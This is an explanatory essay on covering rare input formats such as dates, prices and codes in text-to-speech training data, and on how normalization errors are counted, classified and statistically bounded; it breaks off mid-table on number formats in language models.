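# Designing training data to cover rare input formats

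## Rare input formats and the two ways to get training data for them

A rare input format is a way of writing or presenting an input that is legitimate but seldom appears in the data from which a machine-learning model learned its task. Models often get such inputs wrong while handling the ordinary versions well. Researchers have studied the problem longest in text-to-speech systems, programs that turn written text into spoken audio. Such a system might have to read this sentence to a customer in the United States:

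*Order part AX-4071 by 03/04/2026 for $1,250.50, or call (415) 555-1212.*

A human reader would say roughly "Order part A X four zero seven one by March fourth, twenty twenty-six, for one thousand two hundred fifty dollars and fifty cents, or call four one five, five five five, one two one two." A machine could plausibly misread the part number, the date, the price, or the phone number.

| Written form | Right reading | A plausible wrong reading |
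|---|---|---|
| AX-4071 | A X four zero seven one | axe minus four thousand seventy-one |
| 03/04/2026 | March fourth, twenty twenty-six | the third of April, twenty twenty-six |
| $1,250.50 | one thousand two hundred fifty dollars and fifty cents | one thousand two hundred fifty dollars and five cents |
| (415) 555-1212 | four one five, five five five, one two one two | four hundred fifteen, five hundred fifty-five to twelve twelve |

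The part number in the table comes out as nonsense, so the customer will probably ask again. The date is worse because "the third of April", the British reading, sounds natural, and a customer who trusts it may order a month late. Speech researchers use the term "unrecoverable error" for a fluent but wrong reading that the listener has no way to correct.

### Written forms and their long tail

Text normalization converts written forms such as "$4.99" or "03/15" into the words a speaker would say. This is difficult because different types of expression, such as dates, times, money, measures and telephone numbers, follow different reading rules. Zhang, Sproat and colleagues (2019) call these types semiotic classes in *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*. The characters alone often do not determine the class. "123" is read "one hundred twenty three" in "123 pages" but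 "one twenty three" in "123 King Ave", and "4/5" may be a date, a fraction or a rating. In Vietnamese, "2/9" can mean the second of September (the national day), two ninths, or a street address (Nguyen, Do and colleagues, 2026, *VietNormalizer*).

*An Expanded Taxonomy of Semiotic Classes for Text Normalization* (van Esch and Sproat, 2017) added many classes that the two had met while building systems across languages, including season and episode labels ("S01/E02"), eyesight ("20/20", read "twenty twenty") and chess moves ("Nc6"). The rules for ordinary numbers don't give the correct reading for any of these.

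Formats like these form a long tail, in which each format is rare but together they make up a noticeable share of what people write. Suppose, for illustration, that users write in 200 unusual formats and each appears in one sentence out of 10,000. Roughly one sentence in fifty then contains an unusual format, which is often enough for customers to complain. Yet a training set of 20,000 sentences holds only two examples of each format on average, and if they fall at random, about 27 of the 200 formats will be missing. A set ten times larger would probably include all 200, but the real tail may be longer. NVIDIA's *Text Normalization* documentation, which accompanies rules for most of the English classes, says that every language has "a long tail of special cases".

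### What a model learns from its training data

A speech model has no rules for reading text aloud unless someone supplies them. It learns from pairs of a text and a recording of someone saying it. A training algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters until its output for each text is close to the recording. If thousands of pairs contain a dollar sign followed by a number, and the speaker always says "dollars" after the number, the model will usually do the same for numbers that appear in none of the pairs. If no pair contains a price with three decimal places, the model's output for one depends on which learned patterns the price happens to resemble. The output will probably sound fluent in either case, because all the recordings are fluent.

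Developers often train models in two stages. Pre-training uses a very large amount of cheap data with no particular task in mind. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a modest amount of more expensive data that suits the task. Developers trained the language models behind chatbots this way, and *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026) describes speech developers using the same method and, in some cases, reusing the pre-trained text models. A developer who wants a model to handle a rare format can add examples of it at either stage.

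### Hand-written rules and models that read raw text

The older solution is to normalize text with a separate system, outside the speech model. The standard example is Kestrel, which Ebden and Sproat (2015) built for Google and describe in *The Kestrel TTS text normalization system*. Its rules first split the text into tokens, which may span several words, as in "Jan. 1, 2012". They assign each token a semiotic class, such as date, and store its contents in a small structured record, here with the month January, the day 1 and the year 2012. A separate set of rules then verbalizes the record as "January the first twenty twelve". The intermediate record lets Kestrel reorder the parts before it produces any words. For example, it swaps the currency and the amount in "$30", because the currency is spoken last. Linguists write most of these rules by hand for each language, as finite-state grammars,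 which run quickly. Statistical components handle a few jobs that are hard to write rules for, such as deciding whether a capitalized string is a word or a series of letters. By 2015 millions of people used Kestrel every day, in nineteen languages. Sproat and Jaitly (2016), in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, checked about 1,000 examples by hand and estimated its overall error rate at about 0.1% in English and 2.1% in Russian.

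Rules are predictable, and an engineer can find and correct one that goes wrong, but they fail on rare formats because a rule covers only what its writer thought of. *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for speech models, reports that the rule-based normalizer WeText misreads "$1,890.125375". WeText puts "dollars" after the first decimal digit, then reads the remaining 25375 as a separate whole number. Simpler rules can fail on more common inputs. The speech company ElevenLabs publishes a short sample script for expanding prices, and its pattern for money allows either no decimals or exactly two. Given "$2.5 million", the script would output "two dollars" and leave ".5 million" unconverted. Cartesia's *Text normalization* documentation says its normalizer does not convert hyphenated ranges such as "1999-2000" in any language, and advises customers to write "to" instead.

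Many newer speech models drop most of this machinery, take raw or barely processed text, and infer the readings from their training pairs. King, who has led the field's annual Blizzard Challenge evaluations since 2007, regards this as a backward step in text processing. He reports that systems now make "silly errors" that the older ones never made, and he doubts that paired text and speech will ever contain enough examples of all the cases that rules handle easily.

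Recent measurements mostly support his view. In *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS*, Xiang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested six speech models, including their own, on 1,375 Chinese and English cases containing numbers, dates, currencies, codes and formulas. Their model did best, getting 68.7% of the Chinese cases and 65.7% of the English cases right. In English, it got 78.2% right on numbers, dates and times, 61.5% on serial numbers, codes and addresses, and 45.1% on formulas, units and symbols. They chose hard cases, so these figures don't measure accuracy on everyday text, but the ordering of the three categories is what one would expect if models do worse on rarer formats.

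How well a speech model reads raw text can depend heavily on the input it was built to receive. *Alania-2* (2026) designed its Turkish model to take text from a rule-based normalizer. On 150 constructed sentences in the style of clinic and customer-service messages, the model's word error rate (roughly, the share of words that come out wrong) was 6.4% with normalized text and 66.7% with raw text. Of the 96 sentences containing digits, it read 86 correctly from normalized text and none from raw text. The gap was much smaller for VoxCPM2, the model that generated most of Alania-2's training audio. In a separate test on prompts written to stress normalization, it got 5.6% of characters wrong on normalized text and 10.9% on raw text. So a speech model can learn to read raw text tolerably well, though normalization still helps on these tests.

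The largest language models are now much better at this than any of the speech models above. In *Last Words*, Li and Sproat (2026) invented six languages with different number systems and showed Claude Opus 4.8, a language model Anthropic released in May 2026, a few dozen examples from each. They then asked the model to write 500 other numbers in words. It made no errors in four of the languages, and its apparent errors in the other two came from a mistake in the researchers' answer key and missing examples. Sproat had issued a public challenge on this problem four years earlier, and he and Li now call number reading practically solved. They add that solving it took an enormous model. A speech system that must answer a telephone caller without a pause often has to use a small one.

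### Scraped data and seeded data

A developer who wants a model to handle rare input formats can get training examples from two sources. Scraped data is collected as it occurs, mostly from the web, with no control over which formats appear. Seeded data consists of examples that someone has written or selected so that particular formats appear a chosen number of times.

Scraped speech costs little per hour but a lot in total. King describes the usual pipeline, which crawls YouTube, podcast feeds and audiobooks, cuts the audio into segments, filters out the poor ones, and transcribes the rest with a speech recognizer. This yields 10,000 to 100,000 hours. Errors in the transcripts make the model slur or mispronounce words. The recognizer also determines how the text is written. If it writes every spoken date in the form "March 4, 2026", the model won't learn to read "03/04/2026", however much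 audio it trains on.

Scraping hardly works for a separate normalizer, which learns from written text paired with its spoken wording. Sproat and Jaitly observe that no English speaker needs to be told that "6ft" is "six feet", so nobody writes such pairs down, whereas translators produce parallel texts because readers need them. The two researchers instead ran 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia through Kestrel and trained on its output. This labeled all the text, but the data still wasn't seeded, because the formats were whatever Wikipedia's editors used. Some of their models had very good overall accuracy but still occasionally read "£900" as "nine hundred Euros".

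Seeded data instead requires someone to list the formats, decide how each should be read, write sentences that contain them, and obtain audio from a voice actor in a studio or from another speech model. Any format left off the list will be missing from the data. Dates alone vary in order, separator and length of year, so the number of combinations grows quickly. Designers can limit it with covering arrays, which are short lists of cases that still include every combination of a few of these choices.

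*CosyVoice 3* (2025) describes two ways to automate parts of this work. The first passes raw text through a rule-based normalizer, has an earlier speech model read the result aloud, and pairs that audio with the original raw text. Any mistake in the rules therefore becomes a training example. The second starts from existing recordings and uses a language model to turn the transcripts back into written forms, for example by adding the currency sign to a spoken price. The developers added both kinds of pairs to the main training set and found that the new model could read raw text directly, with better coverage of special symbols. Xiang and colleagues also trained their model on "hard-case data" for numbers, symbols and mathematical notation, which may be part of the reason it came first on their test.

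ElevenLabs' *Best practices* guide says its speech models may misread telephone numbers, zip codes and email addresses, often because the training data lacked such items and smaller models fail to generalize to them. For example, the company's larger Multilingual v2 model reads "$1,000,000" correctly, while the small, fast Flash v2.5 reads it as "one thousand thousand dollars". A larger model may read a format correctly even with few or no training examples of it, but a smaller one is more likely to need them.

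The guide recommends using the larger model, having a language model expand the text first, or preprocessing it with rules. It does not suggest adding training data, presumably because customers cannot do that. Rime, another speech company, asks its customers to test every date format their software can produce, every currency they will quote and the longest realistic account number before going live. A list of those test cases would be close to a specification for seeded data, written by the people who know which formats will arrive.

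Whether a developer should act on such a list depends on when seeded examples fix these failures, how many each format needs, whether training on one format helps with similar ones, and what else in the model the examples disrupt. It is harder to know whether the method extends to inputs where a mistake is dangerous, such as a rare flight condition for an aircraft, an unusual road scene for a car, or a harmful request to a language model in a form its safety training never included.

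## How errors on rare formats are counted and classified

To find out whether seeded examples have helped, a developer has to count errors before and after adding them. The usual measure is a single accuracy figure for the whole test set, which barely changes when a model misreads rare formats. Sproat and Jaitly encountered this problem in 2016, and their results still show it clearly, though the models they tested are long out of date.

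### What one accuracy figure hides

The Wikipedia text was split into 100 files, with about 90 used for training and the last few for testing. The English test covered about 92,000 tokens, where a token is a word, a punctuation mark or an expression such as a date. The right output is a marker meaning "leave this alone" for an ordinary word and a silence marker for most punctuation, so only the remaining tokens need converting.

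Their first model used one neural network to propose readings for each token and another to pick the reading that best suited the sentence. It got 99.3% of the tokens right, but its accuracy varied widely between semiotic classes.

| Class | Tokens in the test | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 67,954 | 99.6% |
| Punctuation | 17,729 | 100.0% |
| Dates | 2,808 | 96.5% |
| Letter sequences | 1,348 | 93.9% |
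| Cardinal numbers | 1,069 | 94.4% |
| Characters read one by one | 1,017 | 96.9% |
| Measures | 142 | 94.4% |
| Ordinal numbers | 103 | 90.3% |
| Decimals | 89 | 97.8% |
| Web and email addresses | 49 | 24.5% |
| Digit sequences | 37 | 24.3% |
| Money | 37 | 89.2% |
| Fractions | 16 | 56.2% |
| Times | 8 | 75.0% |
| Street addresses | 4 | 75.0% |
| All tokens | 92,447 | 99.3% |

Overall accuracy is the average of the class accuracies, weighted by each class's share of the tokens. Ordinary words and punctuation make up about 93% of the tokens, so a program that left every word unchanged and output silence for all punctuation would score about 93% without reading any numbers. On the other 6,764 tokens, the model made roughly 370 errors, an accuracy of about 94.5%. It read 9 of the 37 digit sequences and 12 of the 49 addresses correctly. Reading all 86 correctly would have raised overall accuracy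 by 0.07 percentage points.

Giving every class equal weight brings the average down to about 80%, but then four street addresses count as much as 67,954 words. For digit sequences, the row for that class is much more useful than either average.

Sproat and Jaitly also scored test tokens that had occurred in the training data separately from those that had not. In English, the model got 99.5% of the tokens that had occurred there right, and 82.9% of the 475 that had not.

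Their second model, a single network that turned characters directly into words, scored 99.7% overall and 86.5% on digit sequences. It also got every web and email address right, but that score covered only 21 addresses, down from 49, so the two address scores are not based on the same items. The scoring leaves out tokens for which a model produces no output, which the two researchers admit gives the model the benefit of the doubt. This may or may not explain the smaller number of addresses.

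The answer key was also Kestrel's own output, so a score of 99.7% means 99.7% agreement with Kestrel. Kestrel's error rate in English is about 0.1%, which is a seventh of the first model's rate and a third of the second's. As models improve, mistakes in the key make up a larger share of the reported errors.

### Unrecoverable errors

An accuracy figure also treats all wrong readings alike. These are some that Sproat and Jaitly's two models produced:

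| Written form | Model's reading | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | six | the number is ten times too small |
| 82.55 mm | eighty two one five five meters | the decimal point became a "one", and millimeters became meters |
| 2 mA | two units | the milliamperes are gone |
| £900 million | nine hundred million euros | the currency should be pounds |
| 11/10/2008 | the tenth of October two thousand eight | the month should be November |
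| 16 ГБ (Russian) | sixteen hours | gigabytes became hours |

Zhang and colleagues, the Google group whose 2019 paper followed this one, drew the distinction the field still uses, between errors that leave the message intact and unrecoverable errors. If a system reads "the road is 45 km long" as "forty five kilometer long", the grammar is wrong but the listener still gets the message. If it says "thirty five kilometers long", the error is unrecoverable. A listener may notice an unrecoverable error without being able to correct it. For example, "sixteen hours" is an odd size for a hard disk, but nobody could tell from it that the disk holds sixteen gigabytes. The wrong month in the table is worse, because nothing in the sentence sounds odd.

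Such errors are fluent because a network trained on many sentences learns which kinds of words follow a number, and it sometimes replaces the right word with another of the same kind. Sproat and Jaitly found that the network proposing readings had the right one among its candidates for 99.8% of tokens, while the full model chose correctly for 99.3%. So the right reading was available in about 70% of the errors. The rest of the sentence often doesn't show which reading is right, since "twenty seconds" and "twenty kilograms" are both good English. Context can even cause the error. Zhang and colleagues give the date "April 12, 908", which a model may read as "nineteen o eight" because nearly every date of that form in Wikipedia has a four-digit year.

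In *Boring Problems Are Sometimes the Most Interesting* (2022), Sproat writes that numbers often come out wrong by a power of ten, as when a model reads 100,000 as "ten thousand". He argues that these errors are worse because they are rare, since a developer can never be sure the system won't misread the next number.

### Six kinds of error, and two rankings

If some errors matter more than others, the ranking of two systems can change depending on which errors one counts. *A Chat About Boring Problems* (Zhang, Bartley and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known example. The paper came mostly from NVIDIA, and its Zhang is not the Zhang of the Google paper. It compared Kestrel with GPT-4, a general language model. The researchers gave GPT-4 28 example sentences that covered each common type of expression at least twice. For every test sentence, they collected 20 answers from GPT-4 and kept the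 most common one.

The group started from the fact that many expressions have several acceptable readings. An American may read the telephone number 312-236-2012 as "three twelve, two thirty six, twenty twelve" or digit by digit, and a test that accepts only one of these will count correct readings as errors. Other readings keep all the information but don't suit the context, such as a date of birth read as "zero three zero two two thousand one". The group sorted true errors into six categories, with these counts for 7,551 Wikipedia sentences:

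| Category | What it covers | GPT-4 | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format | the right information in a form that does not suit the context | 64 | 143 |
| Translation | non-English text converted wrongly | 12 | 26 |
| Paraphrase | words replaced, dropped or moved, such as "suggested" for "mooted" | 12 | 1 |
| Artifact | added remarks, such as "Sure, I can do that" | 10 | 3 |
| Fix | unrequested corrections of grammar or spelling | 6 | 0 |
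| Other | anything else | 4 | 0 |
| Total | | 108 | 174 |
| Unrecoverable | | 9 | 1 |

Kestrel's categories add up to 173, one short of the published total. Format errors are recoverable by definition, but the group had to decide case by case whether errors in the other categories were recoverable.

GPT-4 made about 40% fewer errors than Kestrel, but it made nine unrecoverable errors to Kestrel's one. Kestrel's rules usually preserve what the writer wrote, even when the reading is stilted, and 143 of its 174 errors are stilted readings that keep the meaning. Its one unrecoverable error was in "student stories of 9/11", where it read the date as "nine elevenths". GPT-4 read that phrase correctly, but it read the catalogue number "cd 004913" as "c d four zero four nine one three", turning the first zero into a four.

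Which system is better depends on how much worse an unrecoverable error is than any other error. If it is *w* times as bad, GPT-4's weighted error total is 99 + 9*w* and Kestrel's is 173 + *w*, so GPT-4 is better when *w* is below 9.25 and Kestrel is better when *w* is above it. A service that reads encyclopedia articles aloud might set *w* below 9.25 and choose GPT-4, while one that reads out drug doses would surely set it far higher and choose Kestrel.

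The NVIDIA group drew a more favorable conclusion. It considered most of the nine errors minor, counted three as egregious, and thought a few added constraints might remove them. That is a reasonable view of nine sentences, but at the same rates, a service that reads a million such sentences would produce about 1,200 unrecoverable errors with GPT-4 and about 130 with Kestrel. The gap is probably not due to chance. If the two systems were equally prone to these errors, ten of them would split 9 to 1 or more unevenly only about 2% of the time.

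The method misses mistakes that both systems share, because Kestrel's output again served as the key and the group read by hand only the 540 sentences where GPT-4 differed from it. Counting shared mistakes would add equally to both totals, so Kestrel's lead would stay at 66 errors, but the 40% difference would shrink.

The Google group had found the same pattern in 2019 with a much smaller network, on about 540,000 tokens that human annotators had corrected. The network's error rate was 0.28%, and the group estimated Kestrel's at 0.67%. Yet the network sometimes read the Roman numeral II as "the third", and occasionally read an ordinary word as an unrelated one, such as "but" as "Sunday", which Kestrel never does. The newest language models may now match Kestrel in this respect, at least for plain numbers, where Li and Sproat found no real errors.

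### How many test cases a rare format needs

Some rows of the class table are also weak because they are based on very few examples. The model read 6 of 8 clock times correctly, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 35% to 97%. A shallower version of the same model read 5 of the 8 correctly, so the measured benefit of the deeper network on clock times is one more correct reading.

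A perfect score on a small test is also easy to overrate. Suppose a model fails on a format with probability *p*, independently each time. It passes all *n* cases with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that still leaves a 5% chance of a perfect score is therefore *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 20 cases this is 13.9%, so a model that passes all 20 may still fail on about one input in seven.

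| Cases, all passed | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If a model passes all *n* test cases for a format, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n* when *n* is more than about 20. Showing that a model fails on fewer than 1% of inputs in each of 200 formats takes about 60,000 cases, even if it passes every one. Collecting that many from ordinary text is impractical. Sproat and Jaitly's sample had 8 clock times in about 92,000 tokens, so finding 299 would take about 3.5 million tokens, and someone would have to check the readings. Test designers therefore write the cases they need, as designers of seeded training data do.

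Exposing a frequent failure takes far fewer test cases than ruling out a rare one. If a model gets 9 of 37 digit sequences right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 41%, which is poor even at the top of that range. A developer short of time can run ten or twenty cases of each format and fix whatever breaks, but the formats that pass may still have rarer failures.

The arithmetic also assumes that the cases are independent samples of what users will send. Twenty sentences made from one template, with only the amount changed, carry less information than twenty different sentences. Many current systems also give different output each time they process the same input. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 voice agents several times through the same simulated customer calls and scored each call for accuracy. The median gap between the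 share of scenarios an agent passed at least once and the share it passed every time was 44 percentage points. Those scores cover whole conversations, and reading codes and amounts aloud is only one part of them, but one recording per test case is clearly a poor measure of reliability.

### Tests of spoken output

Sproat and Jaitly, and the two groups led by researchers named Zhang, scored written text, but customers hear audio. A speech model that takes raw text may also produce no written reading to check. King expects a new generation of evaluations to catch the text-processing errors that older listening tests missed.

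In the test by Xiang and colleagues, the speech model reads each test case aloud and a speech recognizer transcribes the audio. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then receives the original text, the transcript, a list of acceptable readings that people wrote in advance, and a note on what the category is meant to test. It marks the expression being tested right or wrong and ignores the rest of the sentence. The group's own model, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, ranked first with about two thirds of the cases right, but its scores varied widely between categories.

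| Category | Examples | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers, dates and times | 2023-12-01, VII | 84.2% | 78.2% |
| Money and finance | €99.99, $4.8M | 43.7% | 82.8% |
| Abbreviations and mixed readings | U-lock, CRISPR | 50.6% | 59.4% |
| Serial numbers, codes and addresses | V3.2.1, sales-2024@ali.com | 89.7% | 61.5% |
| Formulas, units and symbols | ΔG = ΔH − TΔS | 43.8% | 45.1% |
| All cases | | 68.7% | 65.7% |

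The overall scores depend on how many cases of each kind the testers included. With more money amounts and fewer serial numbers, the Chinese score would have been lower and the English score higher.

Testing on hard cases lowers these scores a great deal. On SEED-TTS-Eval, a standard test of ordinary sentences, the same system gets only 1.54% of English words wrong. Suppose one sentence in fifty contains a hard expression, as in the long-tail illustration above, and the system misreads 34% of these. Hard expressions then cause errors in about 0.7% of all sentences, but a customer who reads serial numbers to callers all day will see an error rate much closer to 34%.

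Systems that do about equally well on ordinary sentences can differ greatly on hard cases. LongCat-AudioDiT, another of the six, did slightly better than Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS on the standard English test, with 1.50% of words wrong, but it got only 7.4% of the hard cases right in English and 2.0% in Chinese.

*How Accurately Do Commercial Streaming Text-To-Speech Models Pronounce Non-Standard Text?* comes from Async, a company that makes speech models, so its rankings deserve some caution, but the method is useful. The test has more than 1,000 sentences containing over 2,200 expressions in 31 categories, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores the audio directly. Async reports accuracy for single expressions and for whole sentences, which pass only if every expression in them is right. Sentence accuracy is therefore always lower. With a little over two expressions per sentence, a model that reads 90% of expressions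 correctly gets roughly 79% of sentences right, if its errors are independent. Async sensibly drops categories with fewer than 30 items from its breakdown, though even a perfect score on 30 items is compatible with a failure rate of 9.5%.

### Wrong text or wrong sound

A wrong recording doesn't show whether the system chose the wrong words or chose the right words and pronounced them unclearly. The two errors need different fixes, because more training examples of dates will not correct unclear pronunciation.

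*StreamTN* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests the text normalization step alone, using a small Chinese normalizer and 1,262 held-out items in 14 categories with hand-corrected answers. It aligns each output with the answer character by character and counts matches, substitutions, insertions and deletions. The final score combines the share of output characters that match the answer with the share of answer characters that appear in the output. Every character counts the same, so a system that gets one digit of a price wrong in a 40-character answer still scores 97.5% on that item. Word error rate, the usual measure for audio, has the same flaw. Bogavelli and colleagues point out that a confirmation code with one wrong character scores almost perfectly but is useless.

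Their own measure tests the other half of the system, the speech output. A model that can process audio compares the recording with the text the agent meant to say, paying particular attention to codes, dates and amounts of money. If the intended text already had the wrong date and the voice read it correctly, the error came from an earlier step. For speech-to-speech systems with no intended text, the model can only check whether the voice correctly repeated the key items from the caller's words and the database.

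Developers can also keep the speech model fixed and change only its input. *Building and Evaluating Fixed-Voice Thai TTS from Synthetic Speech* (2026) describes such an experiment on 1,531 difficult Thai items. A language model that wrote expressions out in words changed 12.3% of the inputs and raised the share of keywords spoken correctly from 68.9% to 69.2%. Better handling of pronunciation changed 7.3% of the inputs and raised that share to 70.0%. At least 1.1 of the original 31 points of error therefore came from the input text. The true figure may be much larger, since the experiment tested only these two repairs. The Turkish model Alania-2 is an extreme case, since it could read digits only after a normalizer had spelled them out.

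Judges that work from a transcript add another source of error. A speech recognizer favors likely words, so it may transcribe a slightly garbled "fifteen" as if it had been spoken clearly. In the test by Xiang and colleagues, the judge also ignores apparent recognition errors, some of which could be real misreadings. Async's judge doesn't use a separate recognizer, but it also writes a transcript before it decides.

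### Convention or meaning

Many apparent errors are only differences of convention. The Google group reviewed 4,330 mismatches between its network and the human annotators and found that 2,794 of them, almost two thirds, were not errors, since either the network's reading was an acceptable variant or the answer key was wrong. Of the 540 sentences on which GPT-4 and Kestrel disagreed, at least 258 contained no error by either system.

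Language-model judges also have difficulty when an input has more than one acceptable reading. Async had linguists review about 300 of its judge's decisions, and they agreed with 97.4%. The disagreements came from three sentences, and in each the judge was stricter than the linguists. It rejected "two hundred twelve" for the area code 212, "ten e three" for 10e3, and "d m" for d/m, all of which people say. In *EmergentTTS-Eval*, the judge preferred "sequel" to the equally correct "S Q L".

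A strict test counts errors that no listener would mind, and a forgiving one can miss errors that matter. *mu-bench* (2026) measures this trade-off for speech recognizers, which turn speech into text rather than text into speech. Its procedure for forgiving differences in spelling and format reconciled 49.3% of the 20,357 transcripts that did not exactly match the reference, so about half the mismatches were matters of writing style. But of the 263 errors that human raters had called significant, it also rewrote 12 to match the reference, so they were not counted.

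## What more scraped data does and does not fix

The easiest response to errors on rare formats is to scrape more text or audio and retrain. Whether this works depends on how rare the format is and whether anyone publishes the kind of example the model needs.

### How much text a rare format needs

Suppose a format appears in a share *p* of all sentences, and a developer collects *n* sentences at random. The chance that none of them contains the format is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. A format that occurs once per million sentences therefore has about a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of one million. Three million sentences reduce that chance to 5%, but they contain only three examples on average. Getting 100 examples on average takes 100 million sentences.

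At five seconds per sentence, 100 million sentences would last about 139,000 hours, more than the 10,000 to 100,000 hours King gives for a scraped speech corpus. A 10,000-hour corpus would contain about seven examples.

Scraping more data helps much less with combinations of rare formats. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 contains a price with an apostrophe as the thousands separator (1'250.50), and one in 10,000 contains a date with dots (04.03.2026). A million sentences would contain about 100 examples of each, but if the two formats occur independently, only about one sentence in 100 million would contain both.

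| Sentences collected | Format found once per million: expected examples | Chance of none | Pair found once per 100 million: expected examples | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 37% | 0.01 | 99% |
| 3 million | 3 | 5% | 0.03 | 97% |
| 10 million | 10 | under 0.01% | 0.1 | 90% |
| 100 million | 100 | almost zero | 1 | 37% |
| 10 billion | 10,000 | almost zero | 100 | almost zero |

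Two properties that each occur once per million sentences would coincide once in a trillion.

Properties of real text are seldom independent. Swiss writers use both the apostrophe and the dotted date, so the pair in the table is probably far more common than multiplying their rates suggests. A price written with an apostrophe next to an American telephone number may be rarer than the product of the two rates, but a Swiss company with American customers could send that combination to its speech system every day. Scraping more of the web reproduces the web's proportions, regardless of what the company's customers need.

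### Large numbers of rare events

Speech researchers worked on this problem long before they used neural networks. Older systems predicted how long each speech sound should last from factors such as the sound itself, its neighbors, the stress on its syllable and its position in the phrase. In English and German, these factors can combine in tens of thousands of ways. Möbius (2003), in *Rare Events and Closed Domains*, explains that most of these combinations are extremely rare, a pattern statisticians call a "large number of rare events". He cites Jan van Santen's 1995 calculation that a random sentence of 50 sounds has a more than 95% chance of containing a combination that occurs at most once in a million sounds. For that to be true, there must be at least 19,000 such combinations. A designer could reasonably ignore any one of them, but ignoring them all would leave a gap in nearly every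 sentence of that length.

van Santen (1997), in *Combinatorial issues in text-to-speech synthesis*, went on to measure how fast a larger training set closes such gaps. By Möbius's account, he looked at diphones, recorded units that run from the middle of one sound to the middle of the next, together with a few features of their context. A training set of 25,000 combinations had a 3% chance of containing everything in a random test sentence. Raising that chance to 75% took more than 150,000 combinations.

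The measure is strict because one missing unit makes the whole sentence count as uncovered. For a 50-unit sentence, a 3% chance of full coverage means each unit has about a 93% chance of being covered, and a 75% chance of full coverage means each unit has about a 99.4% chance.

Andersen and Hoequist (2003), in *Keeping rare events rare*, replied that part of the problem lay in how the critics had formulated it, and that their own work on Danish showed it need not be fatal. One reason to agree is that a language's sound patterns rule out many of the combinations that simple multiplication counts. Another is that a model may handle a combination absent from its training data by extrapolating from similar ones, and Möbius himself favored duration models that do this well. Some bad guesses also matter more than others, since a slightly long vowel only sounds a little odd, while a wrong month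 is an unrecoverable error.

### A hundred times more Wikipedia

Sproat and Jaitly tested how much extra scraped text helps text normalization. They trained their single-network model on the full 1.1 billion words of Wikipedia, then again on only 11.4 million tokens, roughly the amount they thought a small team could label by hand for a new language. One of them had labeled 1,000 tokens in about seven minutes. At that pace, one person would need about 1,300 hours to label the small set and about 64 working years to label the full corpus.

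| Class | Tokens in the test | Correct, full corpus | Correct, 11.4 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 92,416 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Dates | 2,808 | 99.9% | 97.4% |
| Cardinal numbers | 1,067 | 98.9% | 99.1% |
| Measures | 142 | 98.6% | 95.8% |
| Digit sequences | 37 | 86.5% | 70.3% |
| Money | 36 | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Fractions | 13 | 92.3% | 84.6% |
| Clock times | 8 | 75.0% | 62.5% |

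Only the result for dates is solid. The number of misread dates rose from about 3 to about 73, far too large a change to be chance. The drop in accuracy looks larger for digit sequences, but errors there rose only from 5 to 11. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that wide would appear in about one comparison in six, treating the two sets of results as independent samples. The models differ by four tokens on measures and by one each on fractions and clock times, so those differences provide almost no evidence about the value of more data.

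The errors on dates were concentrated in dates written entirely in digits. The model read "2008-07-28" as "the eighteenth of september seven thousand two". Dates are the most common class that needs real conversion, so the smaller training set must have held many thousands of them, though presumably few in this form. A count of examples by class would not have revealed the shortage.

Scraping a hundred times more text almost completely fixed the errors on that format, but the model trained on the full corpus still misread 5 of the 37 digit sequences and turned "2 mA" into "two million liters".

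The returns also diminish. Using the full training set instead of the small one cut the share of English test tokens that the model had never seen from 3.1% to 0.5%. With the small set, these unseen tokens caused roughly two fifths of all the errors. The model got 95.0% of the unseen tokens right after training on the small set and 90.6% after training on the full one. The two groups of unseen tokens are different, and those still unseen after a billion words of Wikipedia are likely to be the strangest, so the drop doesn't mean that more data made the model worse at generalizing.

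Most of the text a larger scrape adds is also of little use for this task. Sproat and Jaitly found that tokens needing no conversion dominated the training, so the model learned to leave too many tokens unchanged. They got the best results by giving it only about one in ten of the ordinary words and punctuation marks. They suggested that choosing training text with more examples of the categories the model handled poorly might help further, but did not try it.

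### Readings that nobody writes down

More scraped text doesn't help with readings that people never write down, such as "six feet" for "6ft". Sproat and Jaitly could train on a billion words only because Kestrel had supplied the readings. Zhang and colleagues at Google concluded that people must curate this kind of data because it can't be scraped.

They also considered whether recordings paired with text could fill the gap, and found a problem with each source. Novels and even news stories contain few expressions that need normalizing. Wikipedia has more of them, and volunteers have recorded some of its articles, but the recordings are few, their quality varies, and the article has often changed since the recording. Closed captions often depart from what the speaker said. Newer speech recognizers write "In 1983" without first producing "in nineteen eighty three", so their transcripts don't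 contain the spoken wording that a normalizer has to learn.

The last objection is weaker now than it was in 2019, because a speech model that reads raw text learns from this pairing of the written "In 1983" with audio of someone saying it. But the recognizer's fixed way of writing dates and prices is still a limit, and so is the shortage of hard expressions in ordinary speech. Zhang and colleagues saw no remedy for a fully end-to-end system except "augmenting the training data with targeted examples and hoping for the best".

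### Frequency and accuracy in language models

Language models learn from far more text than any speech model does, but their accuracy still depends on how often a format appears in it. Reddy, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *1,729 vs. १७२९*, gave language models 336 arithmetic problems and changed only how the numbers were written. To estimate how common each format is, they sampled 500,000 documents from each of four large pretraining corpora and counted the numbers whose format was unambiguous. The last column below gives the odds of a right answer relative to the American format, as estimated by their regression.

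| Number format | Example | Share in the corpora | Relative odds of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma groups, decimal point | 922,436.38 | 63.3% | 1 |
| Thin-space groups, decimal comma | 922 436,38 | 10.2% | 0.23 |
| Indian grouping, decimal point | 9,22,436.38 | 9.5% | 0.26 |
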